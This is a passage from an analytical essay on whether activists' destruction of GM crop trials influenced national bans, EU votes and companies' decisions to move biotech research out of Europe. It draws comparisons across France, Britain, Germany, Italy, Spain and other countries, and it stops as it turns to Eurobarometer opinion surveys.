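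In November 2006, Bové and 150 others went to Marc Giblet's farm at Lugos, near Bordeaux, and spoiled GM maize in a store that held 2,000 tonnes. Giblet used his gun, injuring no one, and rammed two of the activists' vehicles. Courts later fined both him and the activists. Roland Douce, a scientist who had coordinated a report favourable to GM crops for the French Academy of Sciences, received threatening letters, including a death threat.

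Claude Lagorce, a farmer and father of four at Girac in south-western France, grew GM maize to feed his pigs. He killed himself on 5 August 2007. Kuntz reports that a flyer for a demonstration in his field that day lay beside him. Kuntz calls his death the worst incident in the harassment of farmers, but the flyer does not establish why he died.

### Kuntz's explanation

Kuntz agrees with Doherty and Hayes that the activists won in France, but he blames the politicians. He argues that trial sites became lawless because the strength of the opponents was "directly correlated to the weakness of politicians". He says ministers condemned the attacks but hinted that the rules were too lax and left the fields unprotected, so activists learned that intimidation worked and asked for more. Kuntz declares an interest in freedom of research.

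His argument is convincing for field trials. Switzerland showed that a government could protect experiments if it was willing to pay. French ministers promised to revive the Colmar trial but never did, and in 2013 another minister let the last GM trial lapse by not answering a letter.

Kuntz's argument that governments yielded to intimidation is less convincing for commercial crops. On his own evidence, Alain Juppé had already refused to let farmers grow Bt-176 before the first French attack. Sarkozy gave up MON810 to get environmental groups to a conference. Both men gave way easily, but it isn't clear that either did so because of intimidation.

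Britain's government behaved much more as Kuntz would have liked. It kept the trials going through four years of attacks and an embarrassing acquittal. In 2003 it sponsored a public debate that drew responses from more than 37,000 people, most of them uneasy about GM crops. According to leaked cabinet papers that an opposition MP quoted to Beckett in Parliament, the public was "unlikely to be receptive" to an approval. Ministers approved the maize anyway, but British farmers still could not grow it commercially, because Bayer no longer expected it to be profitable.

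## Comparing countries with and without crop destruction

France and Britain both had large campaigns, so neither case shows what a government would have done without one. Countries where activists destroyed few or no GM crops give a better idea. A country that adopted strict rules without crop destruction would show that destruction wasn't necessary for them, and a country that stayed lenient despite heavy destruction would show that it wasn't sufficient.

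A cause can matter without being necessary or sufficient. Dropped cigarettes cause some forest fires, even though lightning can also start a fire and a cigarette may not start one if the leaves are wet. Finding that crop destruction was neither necessary nor sufficient would therefore rule out the strongest claims for it but leave open whether it sometimes helped.

### Ten countries

In the table, a ban means a country stopped its farmers from growing a GM crop they could otherwise have planted. The table covers bans from before 2015, when the EU made national bans much easier. Organic farming counts as high if it took up more than 5 percent of farmland around 2000, and low if it took up less than 2 percent.

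| Country | Crop destruction | Commercial growing | Bans before 2015 | Greens in government at the time | Organic farming | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | None on record | Never | From 1997 | No | High | A fifth of voters signed a petition |
| Britain | Heavy | Never | None | – | Medium | Industry agreed to wait for the farm-scale trials |
| France | Heavy | 1998, 2005–2007 | Rapeseed 1997, maize 2008 | Yes in 1997, no in 2008 | Low | Largest farmers' union for GM crops, a smaller one against |
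| Germany | Repeated | Until 2008 | Bt-176 in 2000, MON810 in 2009 | Yes in 2000, no in 2009 | Medium | Strict liability for GM growers |
| Greece | No known campaign | Never | From 1998 | No | Low | Early Greenpeace campaign |
| Italy | Little | Almost none | From 1997 | Yes | High | Largest farmers' union against |
| Netherlands | A few trials | None | None | – | Low | Government in favour, little use for the crops on offer |
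| Portugal | One well-known attack, in 2007 | Since 2005 | None | – | Low | Corn borer a serious pest |
| Spain | Little | Since 1998 | None | – | Low | Corn borer a serious pest, large feed industry |
| Switzerland | Attacks from 2008 | Never | Moratorium from 2005 | No | High | Three referendums |

Activists destroyed crops repeatedly in three of the ten countries, and two of those three had bans. Of the other seven, four had a ban or a moratorium. With so few countries, 67 percent against 57 percent is no real difference. If we count the British industry's promise not to plant as a ban, all three countries with repeated destruction had bans.

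None of the other conditions explains the bans by itself either. Austria, Greece and Switzerland imposed bans without Greens in government, while Finland had Greens in its cabinet from 1995 and became one of the most reliable supporters of GM approvals. Three countries with a lot of organic farming had bans, but Sweden and Finland also had a lot and imposed none. Greece and France had bans despite having little organic farming.

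The distance that a government requires between GM maize and a neighbour's ordinary maize measures strictness more finely than whether the country had a ban. Tiberghien and Papic give the distances that governments had adopted or proposed by 2006: 25 metres in the Netherlands, 50 in Spain, 200 in Denmark and 800 in Luxembourg and Hungary. A circle with a radius of 800 metres covers about 200 hectares, so a Hungarian farmer with even a small field of GM maize would have needed the cooperation of many neighbouring farmers. Luxembourg and Hungary had no campaign of crop destruction, while the Netherlands, which chose the shortest distance, had lost a few field trials to it.

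### Austria

Austria banned Bt-176 maize in February 1997, before the French attacks, and had almost no GM crops in its fields to attack. Tiberghien and Papic list three Austrian trial notifications between 1991 and 2006, compared with 571 in France. *The history of GM crops in Italy* counts notifications in the EU from October 2002 to October 2024 and reports none from Austria.

Researchers, rather than protesters, caused a scandal in 1996 when a company at Tulln, near Vienna, planted GM potatoes before the authorities had given permission. Opponents soon began collecting support for a popular petition, which the Austrian parliament has to consider if at least 100,000 people sign. About a fifth of all voters signed the petition of April 1997, which called for bans on GM food, releases of GM organisms and patents on living things.

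The petition came two months after the ban, so it can't have caused it, though ministers knew it was coming. The petition probably did more to keep the policy in place, since later governments had little reason to defy so many voters. Tiberghien and Papic trace the Austrian position to environmental awareness, a rejection of eugenics and resentment of large countries' power in the EU. These motives are hard to test, but Austrians could have had all of them without any crop destruction.

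Austria is therefore good evidence that crop destruction was not necessary for a national ban. It is weaker evidence about how destruction relates to strict regulation, because the strict regulation came first. Companies had little reason to run trials in a country that would not let farmers plant the resulting crops, so activists had few trials to destroy.

Greece was similar, with 19 trial notifications in all. It had an early ban and joined France in pressing for the 1999 moratorium. Tiberghien and Papic credit a Greenpeace campaign that reached the Greek public before people had formed an opinion.

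### Italy

Activists in Italy had many trials they could target. Companies and institutes there submitted 295 trial notifications up to 2004, more than in Britain. The health minister nevertheless banned Bt maize in 1997, and the government suspended the sale of some foods made from GM maize in 2000. *The history of GM crops in Italy*, by Italian plant scientists and lawyers, attributes the change of policy to a new environmental movement, fear of contamination and dislike of multinational food companies. It also mentions economic interests, including those of European breeders who had fallen behind in the technology. It does not mention the destruction of Italian trials.

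Notifications collapsed after 1999, during the EU moratorium and partly while Alfonso Pecoraro Scanio, a Green, was agriculture minister. In February 2001 scientists protested in the library of the Chamber of Deputies against policies they considered obscurantist. Two years later a decree made planting a GM crop without authorisation punishable by up to three years in prison.

In January 2005 parliament passed a law that was meant to make GM farming possible but finally closed off field trials. It regulated coexistence, meaning the growing of GM, conventional and organic crops near each other. Anyone planting a GM crop had to follow an "experimental protocol" for that species, covering its biology, habitat and reproduction. Parliament set no deadline for writing the protocols, and nineteen years later the agriculture ministry had not approved any. Without a protocol, nobody could start a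 GM trial, even for basic research. In 2023 parliament opened a separate route for gene-edited plants.

Italian trial notifications had already fallen to four a year when the coexistence law passed. The missing protocols are therefore a better explanation of why trials never recovered than of why they collapsed.

One Italian experiment, a planting of GM cherry, olive and kiwi trees at the University of Tuscia, continued under old permits and became the country's longest-running GM trial. In 2012 the state required its leader, Eddo Rugini, to destroy the trees just as they were starting to give results.

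Italy also had a campaign of direct action in favour of GM crops. In 2010 Giorgio Fidenato, a farmer in the north-eastern region of Friuli, planted MON810, published a video of his field and reported himself to the authorities. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that Italy could not demand a national permit for a variety that the EU had already approved, and in 2017 that it could not impose an emergency ban without evidence of a serious risk. The authorities still destroyed Fidenato's maize more than once, and after the EU made bans easier in 2015 he faced fines of €50,000. His legal strategy was much the same as that of the French activists, who also broke the law openly and invited prosecution. Italian farmers still do not grow GM maize despite his two victories, which suggests that winning in court has little effect when the government does not want the policy.

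### Spain and Portugal

Spanish farmers have grown GM maize every year since 1998. They planted 69,411 hectares of MON810 in 2024, according to the Ministerio de Agricultura, Pesca y Alimentación's *Estimación de la superficie total de variedades OMG cultivadas en España* (2024). Guerrero's *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (2025), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, forecast almost 70,000 hectares for 2025. Portugal is the only other EU country where farmers grow a GM crop. The area planted with it there fell from 906 hectares in 2024 to 575 in 2025, according to DGAV's *Relatório de Acompanhamento de 2025* (2026).

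The Spanish area was much larger in 2012, at 116,307 hectares, according to MITECO's *Estimación de la superficie total de variedades OMG cultivadas en España*, an earlier edition of the same estimate. Part of the fall comes from the method. Officials estimate the area from seed sales, and they assumed 85,000 seeds per hectare in 2012 but 95,000 in 2024, so the estimated area fell by 40 percent while seed sales fell by only a third. The area is also volatile. Anses, the French food safety agency, puts the EU total at 48,225 hectares in 2023 and 70,317 in 2024. Guerrero does not list protest as a cause of the long decline, and instead attributes it to scarce water, competition from crops that need less water or are more profitable, and the age of MON810, now an "obsolete" product.

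Spain kept the crop largely because some of its farmers needed it. The corn borer is endemic in the Ebro valley, and Aragon, Catalonia and Navarre planted 90 percent of Spain's GM maize in 2024. The farmers could sell their harvest to a livestock industry that already depended on imported GM soya. By the time other governments were banning MON810, Spanish growers had years of experience with it and would have lost money under a ban, unlike Austrian farmers, who had not been growing it.

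Organic farming has since grown in Spain without displacing the GM maize. Organic land made up 12.31 percent of farmland in 2024, according to La Moncloa's *Organic production statistics report 2024 published* (2025).

Even so, Spain resembles the rest of Europe in some ways. Guerrero reports that most Spanish food manufacturers have removed GM ingredients to avoid having to label them, and that companies and institutes propose few field trials because they see little chance of selling the resulting crops in the EU. Manufacturers can therefore avoid GM ingredients, and field trials can be rare, even in a country with hardly any crop destruction and a government that supports the technology.

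Portugal is a small example of a country where an attack did not change policy. In August 2007 activists trampled about a hectare of GM maize near Silves in the Algarve, and the government kept the crop legal. The authorities still publish the municipality and expected sowing date of every GM field. In 2025 inspectors questioned eight of the growers, and none reported trouble with neighbours, though the sample is too small to show much.

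### Germany

Germany, like France, had both a campaign of open destruction (from 2005) and a ban on MON810 (in 2009), but its strict rules began before the campaign. In 2000 the health minister, Andrea Fischer, a Green, stopped the commercial growing of Bt-176. In 2004 parliament made GM growers liable for contaminating a neighbour's harvest, even if they had followed the rules, and required a public register of GM fields.

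Farmers still planted about 3,200 hectares of MON810 in 2008, mostly in the eastern states. On 14 April 2009 the agriculture minister, Ilse Aigner, banned it. She cited new studies suggesting that the maize harmed ladybirds and water fleas, and insisted that the decision was scientific, not political. In July the government's own biosafety commission concluded that the maize posed no danger to the environment.

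Party politics explains the timing better. Aigner belonged to the CSU, Bavaria's conservative party, which in September 2008 had lost its absolute majority in the state for the first time in 46 years. European elections were due in June 2009 and a federal election in September. The party's leader, Horst Seehofer, and Bavaria's environment minister, Markus Söder, wanted the state free of GM crops, which were unpopular with many of its small farmers. The research minister, Annette Schavan, from the CSU's larger sister party, opposed the ban.

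Aigner also had little reason to fear that the EU would overturn a German ban. France had banned MON810 a year earlier, and on 2 March 2009 a large majority of EU governments had refused to make Austria and Hungary lift their bans. Crop destruction may have helped to keep the maize in the news, but nobody has a reliable count of the German attacks, which makes their influence on the ban hard to judge. Even without them, Aigner's conservative party had enough reason to act six weeks after the EU vote, because it was losing rural voters.

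Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues (2024) report in *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* that German trials continued after the ban and ended in 2017. They attribute the end to a political choice, since no regulation forbade the trials. Kuntz, a co-author, would have had good reason to blame vandalism instead.

### Outside the European Union

In Switzerland, strict rules came from referendums. In 1992 voters approved a constitutional amendment requiring the state to regulate genetic engineering with regard for human safety, the environment and the "dignity of creation", meaning the worth that animals and plants have apart from their use to people. Switzerland required labels on GM food from 1995, before the first American GM soya reached Europe. In 1998 voters rejected a general ban on genetic engineering. Perrez, who was a legal adviser to the Swiss government, argues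 in *Taking Consumers Seriously* that the threat of a referendum forces lawmakers to address the public's main worries in advance, because voters would probably reject a law that ignored them.

In November 2005 Swiss voters approved the five-year moratorium, with 55 percent in favour and a majority in every canton. The government, parliament and scientific organisations had advised against it. The campaigners had built an alliance of farmers and consumers. Parliament has extended the moratorium several times since. The attack at Reckenholz came two and a half years after the vote, so it could not have affected the result.

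India had the opposite combination, with crop destruction followed by mass adoption. In 1998 an Indian seed company and Monsanto began trials of Bt cotton in 40 one-acre plots. According to *Farmer-suicide in India* (Thomas and De Tavernier, 2017), a farmers' movement in Karnataka then announced a campaign called "Cremate Monsanto", and protesters burned trial fields there and in Andhra Pradesh that November. The protests drew on a rumour that the cotton contained a "terminator" gene that made its seeds sterile. Unlike in most of the European actions, some farmers agreed to have their crops burned, and the movement compensated them.

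A lawsuit by the activist Vandana Shiva did more to slow the trials, because the Supreme Court suspended them until regulators could confirm they were safe. Regulators approved the cotton in March 2002, and protesters burned more of it that year. By 2011–12 GM cotton covered 88 percent of India's cotton area. Farmers wanted it so much that many had planted unlicensed versions, which covered an estimated 1.2 million hectares in 2007. India then became strict about food crops, and in 2010 its environment minister put a GM aubergine on hold after public hearings rather than after a wave of crop burning.

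In July 2011 Greenpeace activists cut down a GM wheat trial near Canberra run by CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. Two of them received suspended prison sentences, and Greenpeace paid about A$280,000 in compensation. Australian farmers already grew GM cotton and rapeseed, and the country's rules did not become stricter. Several states later lifted their own bans on GM crops.

In August 2013, protesters in the Philippines uprooted a trial of Golden Rice, a GM variety with a yellow pigment that the body turns into vitamin A. Regulators still approved the rice as food in 2019, and in 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers plant it. The Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024 after opponents, including Greenpeace and a network of farmers and scientists, sued on the grounds that nobody had proved the rice safe.

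India, Australia and the Philippines are evidence against the idea that crop destruction is enough to produce strict rules. But the campaigns there were much shorter than the French one, so we can learn little from them about what years of sustained destruction might do.

### How governments vote

Member states' votes on GM crops allow a more systematic comparison. Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2015), in *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops*, analysed 61 ballots in the committee of member states between 2003 and 2014, and 57 at the next stage, in the Council or the appeal committee that replaced it. Only one of the 118 ballots produced a qualified majority. Austria always voted against approval and the Netherlands always voted for it.

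Smart and colleagues then tested whether a vote depended more on the country or on the crop. They used logistic regression, a method that estimates how factors change the chance of a vote in favour. A model that included only the voting country had a pseudo-R² of 0.44 at the higher stage. This measure is zero if the model does no better than assuming the same chance for every country, and rises as the fit improves. Adding the year, the crop, its trait, its intended use and the applicant's home region raised it only to 0.47, so governments evidently were not judging each crop on its merits.

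The result does not explain why countries differ, and Smart and colleagues did not investigate this. A country's identity covers everything lasting about it, including its public opinion, its farms and any history of protest.

*How EU member states have tried (and failed) to reach agreement* (Mühlböck and Tosun, 2017) summarises a study of the reasons behind Council votes from 2004 to 2014. Ministers were less likely to support an approval if their public was more worried about GM organisms. Ministers from ecological parties were more likely to vote against approval, while those from agrarian parties voted according to the structure of their country's farming. Smart and colleagues, describing an earlier version of the study, add the share of workers in agriculture and the share of organic farming as predictors.

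Neither study included crop destruction as a variable. Setting the votes beside the record of attacks gives no sign that one followed the other:

- Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Cyprus voted against nearly every approval, and none of them had a campaign of destruction.
- Britain voted in favour at least 80 percent of the time in the committee.
- France mostly voted in favour from late 2003 to 2006, by Tiberghien and Papic's account.

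The French votes are the most informative because the government took a fairly permissive position in Brussels when crop destruction was at its height. Its position later became less permissive, which Mühlböck and Tosun link to a gradual shift in public opinion.

But these votes are an imperfect measure of how strict countries are about growing the crops. Most concerned imports for food and feed, and only 8 percent of the votes in the committee were about growing a crop. Destruction may also influence policy partly by raising public worry. If ruined fields alarmed the French public and the public then influenced ministers, a model that controls for public worry would attribute the effect entirely to opinion.

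### Why the countries are not separate experiments

Ten countries are too few to separate the effects of the conditions in the table. Even four yes-or-no conditions, such as destruction, Greens in government, a strong organic sector and a hostile farmers' union, can combine in sixteen ways, so at least six combinations would have no country.

The comparison is also biased in both directions. Activists tended to destroy crops where opposition was already strong, which makes destruction look more effective than it was. Countries that were strict early on, such as Austria, make it look less effective, because they had few trials to destroy.

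The largest difficulty is that EU governments decide together. If French activists helped bring about the moratorium, they also affected Spain, where farmers have had no GM crop newer than MON810 to plant, and a comparison of the two countries would miss that effect.

Ideas spread between countries, as laws did, and some of those ideas involved no crop destruction. In 2003 Tuscany and Upper Austria started a network of regions that wanted to keep GM crops out, and by the end of 2005 it had 40 members, including regions of France and Spain. The Swiss referendum of November 2005 encouraged opponents across the EU. Tiberghien and Papic report that the Austrian government gave the referendum as its reason for calling a European conference on coexistence in Vienna in April 2006.

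## What companies did and the reasons they gave

Unlike governments and most farmers, companies could leave. Those that lost plots in Norfolk could plant in Spain instead, or stop developing GM crops for Europe. Companies that left usually explained why in press releases and interviews, so there is more direct testimony about their motives than about those of ministers.

### The survey of cancelled projects

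In March 2003 the Commission's Joint Research Centre published a survey in *Review of GMOs under Research and Development and in the Pipeline in Europe*, by Karine Lheureux and colleagues. The researchers used questionnaires and personal interviews between February and April 2002. According to Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003), which reproduces the Commission's press release, the survey covered all the major organisations in European plant biotechnology, including smaller firms, universities and public research centres.

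Thirty-nine percent of respondents had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years. The European Commission's *Life sciences and biotechnology* (2003) reports 61 percent for the private sector and 23 percent for the public sector, which implies that about four in ten respondents were from the private sector. *Mass exodus of Europe's biotech companies from GM* (Carrell, 2003) reports 68 percent for large companies, 25 percent for universities and 22 percent for research institutes.

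Mitchell lists companies' three main reasons for cancelling as the unclear legal situation, low public acceptance and an uncertain market. Public bodies tended to cite a lack of funding and doubts about whether the science would work. Neither group gave crop destruction as a leading reason, although the four years included the worst of the damage in Britain. It may have ranked lower on the list, and a manager who ticked "low public acceptance" could have been thinking of activists as well as shoppers.

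CORDIS reports that around 22 percent of respondents gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling a project. If that is 22 percent of everyone surveyed, legal uncertainty was the main reason for more than half of those who had cancelled. If it is 22 percent of only those who had cancelled, nearly four fifths of them had a different main reason.

The gap between companies and public bodies is also less informative than it looks, because the survey counted organisations that had dropped at least one project, and those with more projects had more chances to drop one. If every project in Europe had a 10 percent chance of cancellation, a company with ten projects would have a 65 percent chance of dropping at least one, and an institute with two or three projects would have a 19 to 27 percent chance. The survey's figures are close to these, so companies may have been no more likely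 than institutes to abandon a given project.

The survey did not measure relocation either. The Commission said in a press release that large companies had moved research and trials out of the EU and that small ones had stopped taking part in innovative work. Lheureux and Menrad expected large companies to "continue relocating" but did not count how many had done so. The best evidence of relocation is what individual companies did.

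### Trials that companies gave up

Advanta, an Anglo-Dutch seed company, planted its first GM trials in 1991. It had forty plots in 1996 and one about five years later. Its biotechnology spokesman, Kees Noome, blamed activists for much of the decline. In GMWatch's *R.I.P. GM crops* (2002), he says that "just about every field" in England and France was lost, along with half of the company's Dutch plots in a single year. The company estimated that one attack at Dartington in south-west England in August 1998 caused £600,000 of damage. Noome also said that losing trials could end laboratory work, because researchers need to test a plant outdoors, return to the laboratory to work on its faults, and then test it outdoors again.

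But Advanta had other problems. The Dutch environment minister took fourteen months to grant the first of fifteen permits, and by then the 2000 growing season had begun. Greenpeace and two Amsterdam residents successfully challenged that permit in court. In June 2001 ministers withdrew seven permits, and they soon refused the remaining applications. Noome also expected nobody to earn "a cent" from GM crops for five to ten years, because most consumers did not want them. Advanta had itself made this worse by selling the rapeseed with GM traces that farmers in France and three other countries unknowingly sowed in 2000.

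Noome's account of the British losses is hard to reconcile with the activists' claim that they hit about a fifth of the farm-scale sites, though Advanta's fields may have fared worse than average. In the Netherlands, the refusal of permits would have ended the trials even without attacks. The article congratulates the activists, so whoever wrote it had as much reason as Noome to stress what they had done.

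The evidence that destroying trials made a company abandon them is clearer in Germany. Syngenta, formed in 2000 from the agricultural businesses of Novartis and AstraZeneca, tried several times to test wheat resistant to fungal diseases there. It lost the fields to attacks each time and finally gave up, according to GMWatch's *Syngenta flees Europe altogether* (2004). The attacks were probably the immediate cause, since Syngenta evidently still thought the trial was worth having when it kept replanting.

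Limagrain, a French seed group owned by a farmers' cooperative, warned in 2007 that it would take its GM research abroad if the destruction of GM crops continued. No other company blamed the activists so exclusively. Limagrain had more to lose in France than Monsanto or Syngenta, since its headquarters and its owners' farms were there. But the warning was also a way to pressure the French government, which was then deciding what to concede to environmental groups. The following year, Parliament made destroying GM crops a specific offence. Limagrain has kept its headquarters in the Auvergne.

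### Laboratories and the American market

In October 2003 Monsanto announced it would leave the European wheat and barley business, which it ran from Trumpington, near Cambridge. Friends of the Earth called this a victory over GM crops. Jeff Cox, Monsanto's manager for northern Europe, told BBC News that the group had "got it absolutely wrong", because the company had no GM cereals in Europe. The Independent reported that most of the British staff were breeding conventional wheat and barley. Monsanto said it did all its GM research in the United States.

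Scoop's *Monsanto Exits From European Cereals Business* reproduces the company's explanation that it had bought the business in 1998 largely in the hope of selling hybrid wheat, and that the expected growth had "failed to materialize". Monsanto was also cutting costs elsewhere, and its results announcement lists the European exit alongside savings in its weedkiller business and the end of a programme to produce medicines in plants.

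The GM controversy may have influenced companies indirectly. Industry experts told BBC News that it was expensive to keep researchers in a market where Monsanto could not sell much of what it made. DuPont had planned to use hybrid wheat to introduce GM traits. When it dropped its own European hybrid research in 2002, a spokesman doubted that Europe would accept GM crops even within fifteen years. But both explanations concern sales, and neither company mentioned ruined plots.

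Foreign buyers' refusal to buy GM crops could be enough to stop one in the United States, where activists rarely destroyed trials. In May 2004 Monsanto shelved its herbicide-tolerant wheat, which it had been testing since 1997. Times Higher Education's *The beginning of the end for genetically engineered crop technology?* explains that American and Canadian farmers feared losing their customers in Europe and Japan, which together bought about 45 percent of US wheat exports.

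Two months later Syngenta said it would close its GM research at Jealott's Hill, west of London, with the loss of 130 of the site's 900 jobs. Times Higher Education's *Last biotech moves GM research to US* (2004) reports that academics accused the government of failing to defend British science against anti-GM groups. Syngenta's chief executive, Michael Pragnell, gave McGill a different reason in *Sygenta's Chief Executive comments on biotech foods, EU regulation* (2004). He said the company had four main laboratories and was concentrating on three, two of them in Europe.

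About two thirds of Syngenta's biotechnology research was already in North Carolina. A spokesman told Chemistry World that the company had to develop GM crops in the countries where it would register and sell them, which mainly meant North America. That would have been a good reason to move even if activists had never damaged a British trial. But that reason also depended on the EU's reluctance to approve GM crops, so European opposition may still have influenced the move.

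### BASF's two explanations

In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant-biotechnology division from Limburgerhof, in south-western Germany, to Raleigh in North Carolina, and close two smaller sites, at Gatersleben in Germany and Svalöv in Sweden. The plan affected about 140 jobs, many of which would move to the United States, Berlin or Belgium. Stefan Marcinowski, a board member, said in DW's *Giving in?* (2012) that most consumers, farmers and politicians in much of Europe still did not accept the technology. Peter Eckes, who ran the division, blamed the "socio-political climate" and the regulatory conditions, according to ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012). Neither mentioned crop destruction in these statements, though "socio-political climate" is broad enough to include it.

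BASF also stopped developing GM crops intended only for European farmers, but it continued its existing applications for GM potatoes "to maintain all options" (announcement reproduced by GMWatch, 2012). A year later it dropped the applications for three potatoes: Fortuna, which resists the disease late blight, and the starch potatoes Amadea and Modena. BASF (2013) said it could not justify further investment because of "uncertainty in the regulatory environment and threats of field destructions".

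In *UE*, written for the French GM watchdog Inf'OGM, Meunier (2013) took this as a reference to activists who were being prosecuted after destroying an experimental potato field in Belgium. The attack may have influenced BASF's view of the risk, but the company had already decided in 2012 not to market the potatoes, and it gave other reasons then. With no plan to sell them, BASF had little reason to pay for approval.

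The move was also only a partial break. BASF's plant-biotechnology division had been in North Carolina since 1998, and in February 2012 the company announced a $33 million expansion there to serve its main markets in North and South America (BASF 2012). A year later it was still using a research platform at Limburgerhof, in Germany, to develop fungus-resistant soya. BASF also cut American projects in the same announcement in which it blamed threats of destruction for the end of its potatoes. It cancelled a maize with improved nutritional value and closed six field sites in the Midwest, giving strategic fit and project milestones as the criteria. In 2016 it announced plans for further cuts in both Europe and North America (BASF 2016).

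In July 2013 Monsanto withdrew its pending applications to grow new GM crops in the EU. It said the crops had little commercial prospect there, and that it would concentrate on conventional seed and import approvals. It kept its application to renew approval of MON810, the one GM crop it was already selling to European farmers.

| Decision | Reasons the company gave | Sabotage among them? |
|---|---|---|
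| Advanta ends its European GM work, about 2001 | Lost plots, permits, no demand | Yes |
| Monsanto leaves European wheat and barley, 2003 | Poor growth in hybrid wheat, focus on core businesses | No |
| Syngenta moves British GM research, 2004 | Fewer laboratories, larger American market | No |
| Syngenta gives up German wheat trials, by 2004 | Repeated loss of fields | Yes |
| Limagrain threatens to move research, 2007 | Destruction of trials | Yes |
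| BASF moves its headquarters, 2012 | Consumers, farmers, politicians, regulation | No |
| BASF drops potato applications, 2013 | Uncertain regulation, threats of destruction | Yes |
| Monsanto withdraws applications, 2013 | Poor commercial prospects | No |

Companies mostly cited sabotage when they gave up trials or crops that had to be grown outdoors, and not when they closed laboratories or moved a headquarters. This makes sense, since activists destroyed plants in fields far more often than they attacked laboratories. However, the pattern is based on only eight decisions, the ones that made the news.

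### How far to believe the companies

A company's public explanation for leaving is also part of its lobbying. If the company blames regulation, the government may loosen the rules to keep other companies. If it blames vandals, the police may take more interest. A company may also blame vandals to hide a lack of customers, or not mention them to avoid encouraging more attacks. Statements made for these reasons may still be true, but the motives make it hard to draw conclusions from what a press release includes or omits.

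Where companies moved their work is more informative. A company that feared only for its plots could have tested its crops in a quieter part of the EU and still sold them throughout the bloc. Some trials did move this way. According to the European Commission's study of field trials, Hungary, which joined the EU in 2004, received 26 trial notifications between 2005 and 2007, and Romania received 14 in 2007, its first year of membership. But companies may have chosen Romania for its farmers, who had grown GM soya before the country joined, rather than for its absence of activists.

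Syngenta instead moved its British laboratory to the United States, and BASF moved its headquarters there. Such expensive moves made more sense as a way to get closer to farmers who were buying GM seed than as a way to escape damage to a few fields. In Mitchell's article, Joyce Tait, who directed a research centre on the economics of genomics in Edinburgh, called the companies' response to the moratorium "rational behavior". She expected multinational companies to move their research headquarters if they saw no market in Europe, especially if the public was also hostile to their staff. On that view, the main reason for leaving was commercial, and hostility added to it.

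### Public institutes

Public researchers could not move their work abroad as easily as companies could. A national institute depends on its government for money and studies problems that matter to its country's farmers. INRA, for example, could not test abroad whether its rootstocks protected vines against a virus in the soil of Alsace. Some institutes found hosts abroad for particular experiments, as Rothamsted did in North America, but they could not relocate entirely.

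A public institute could not recover its losses from sales in another country. BASF dropped three potato varieties but carried on with maize and soya for American farmers, while INRA had no such sales when it gave up its vines. The attacks therefore probably did more lasting damage to individual public projects than to the companies whose power the activists objected to.

The institutes' answers to the 2003 survey suggest that lack of money was another pressure. Tait told Mitchell that little in the EU's research programme encouraged work on GM crops, because the Commission would have been reluctant to submit such proposals to the European Parliament. If Tait was right, political hostility was reducing public research through the grant system, which would have affected even institutes whose trials activists had not damaged.

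### Did high costs favour large companies?

Many activists wanted to reduce the power of multinational companies, but the European Commission's study of field trials suggested that destroying trials could have increased it. Unlike a university, a large company can spread the cost of fences and guards over many products.

The evidence up to 2003 does not support this, since large companies were then leaving faster than the institutes. Small and medium-sized companies had made only 6 percent of notifications between 1991 and 2001, or about nine a year, so there were few that could have been driven out. Another possible reason for those that did stop was the strict testing required for GM crops. The NZ Herald reported that smaller companies had gone back to conventional breeding, which did not require it.

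The figures fit the argument better from 2003 to 2007, when large companies returned and public institutes withdrew, but part of this shift reflects a change in crops. Maize rose from 26 percent of notifications up to 2001 to 57 percent in the following years. It was mainly a company crop, accounting for 30 percent of large companies' earlier trials and 6 percent of those at public institutes. Many of the new notifications came from Spain, where there was hardly any destruction. The return of commercial maize trials would therefore have raised the large companies' share even if no institute had left.

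By 2012 the large companies' lead over public bodies in trial applications had shrunk again. GMWatch's *Fewer GM crop trials in Europe* (2012) reports 41 applications up to May, two thirds from large companies (about 27) and a third from public bodies (about 14). The figures for the whole of 2007 were roughly 89 and 17. Even allowing for the missing months, most of the decline was among the large companies, which could afford fences but no longer had much reason to put them up.

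The high cost of running trials probably gave large companies an advantage over public institutes for a few years, and in France and Switzerland the destruction of trials accounted for a considerable part of that cost. Over the whole period, though, the prospect of selling a crop had more influence on who ran trials than the cost did.

### How much of the relocation destruction explains

In France, destruction was probably a major cause of the loss of field trials and, at most, a contributing cause of any wider move of research abroad. Activists were ruining about half of the trials each summer, and Limagrain gave the attacks as its reason for threatening to leave. But companies and institutes still proposed 545 French trial sites between late 2002 and 2007, so even heavy losses had not driven them out. New trials stopped after the government banned MON810, the only GM crop French farmers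 could grow, in early 2008.

**Britain.** Attacks contributed to Advanta's withdrawal, but other factors better explain the two laboratory closures. Monsanto's researchers at Trumpington were mostly breeding conventional cereals, and Syngenta was moving its work to North Carolina, where it already did most of its research. Companies also had few trials left to abandon. GMWatch's *Despairing GM firms halt crop trials* counts 140 licences to grow GM crops in 2002, including 105 for the government's farm-scale trials and 17 for checking whether earlier crops had reseeded, which left 18 for everything else. Bayer's departure in 2004 also had commercial causes.

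**Germany and Belgium.** The destruction of crops ended Syngenta's wheat trials in Germany and may have hastened the end of BASF's potato applications. It explains little of BASF's move to Raleigh, which followed years of expansion there and a long wait for European customers.

**The Netherlands.** Advanta lost plots, but ministers cancelled its permits as well, and those refusals would have stopped its trials anyway.

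BASF closed its site at Svalöv, Sweden, in the same reorganisation that moved its headquarters out of Germany. Sweden had told the Commission a few years earlier that all its GM trials had run to completion, and its government usually supported GM approvals. Swedish researchers lost their jobs mainly because BASF did not expect to sell enough GM crops in the rest of Europe.

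## Opinion surveys and experiments on disruptive protest

Most of the companies that left Europe said they lacked customers there. Crop destruction could have contributed to that by turning shoppers against GM food, even if it did little to frighten managers. If so, public opposition should have grown after the attacks, and most in the countries where activists carried them out.

### Opposition to GM food, 1996 to 1999

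The best figures come from the Eurobarometer, a series of surveys that the European Commission pays for in every member state. In its biotechnology surveys of 1996 and 1999, about 1,000 people per country answered the same questions about GM food. The French and British campaigns began between the two surveys.

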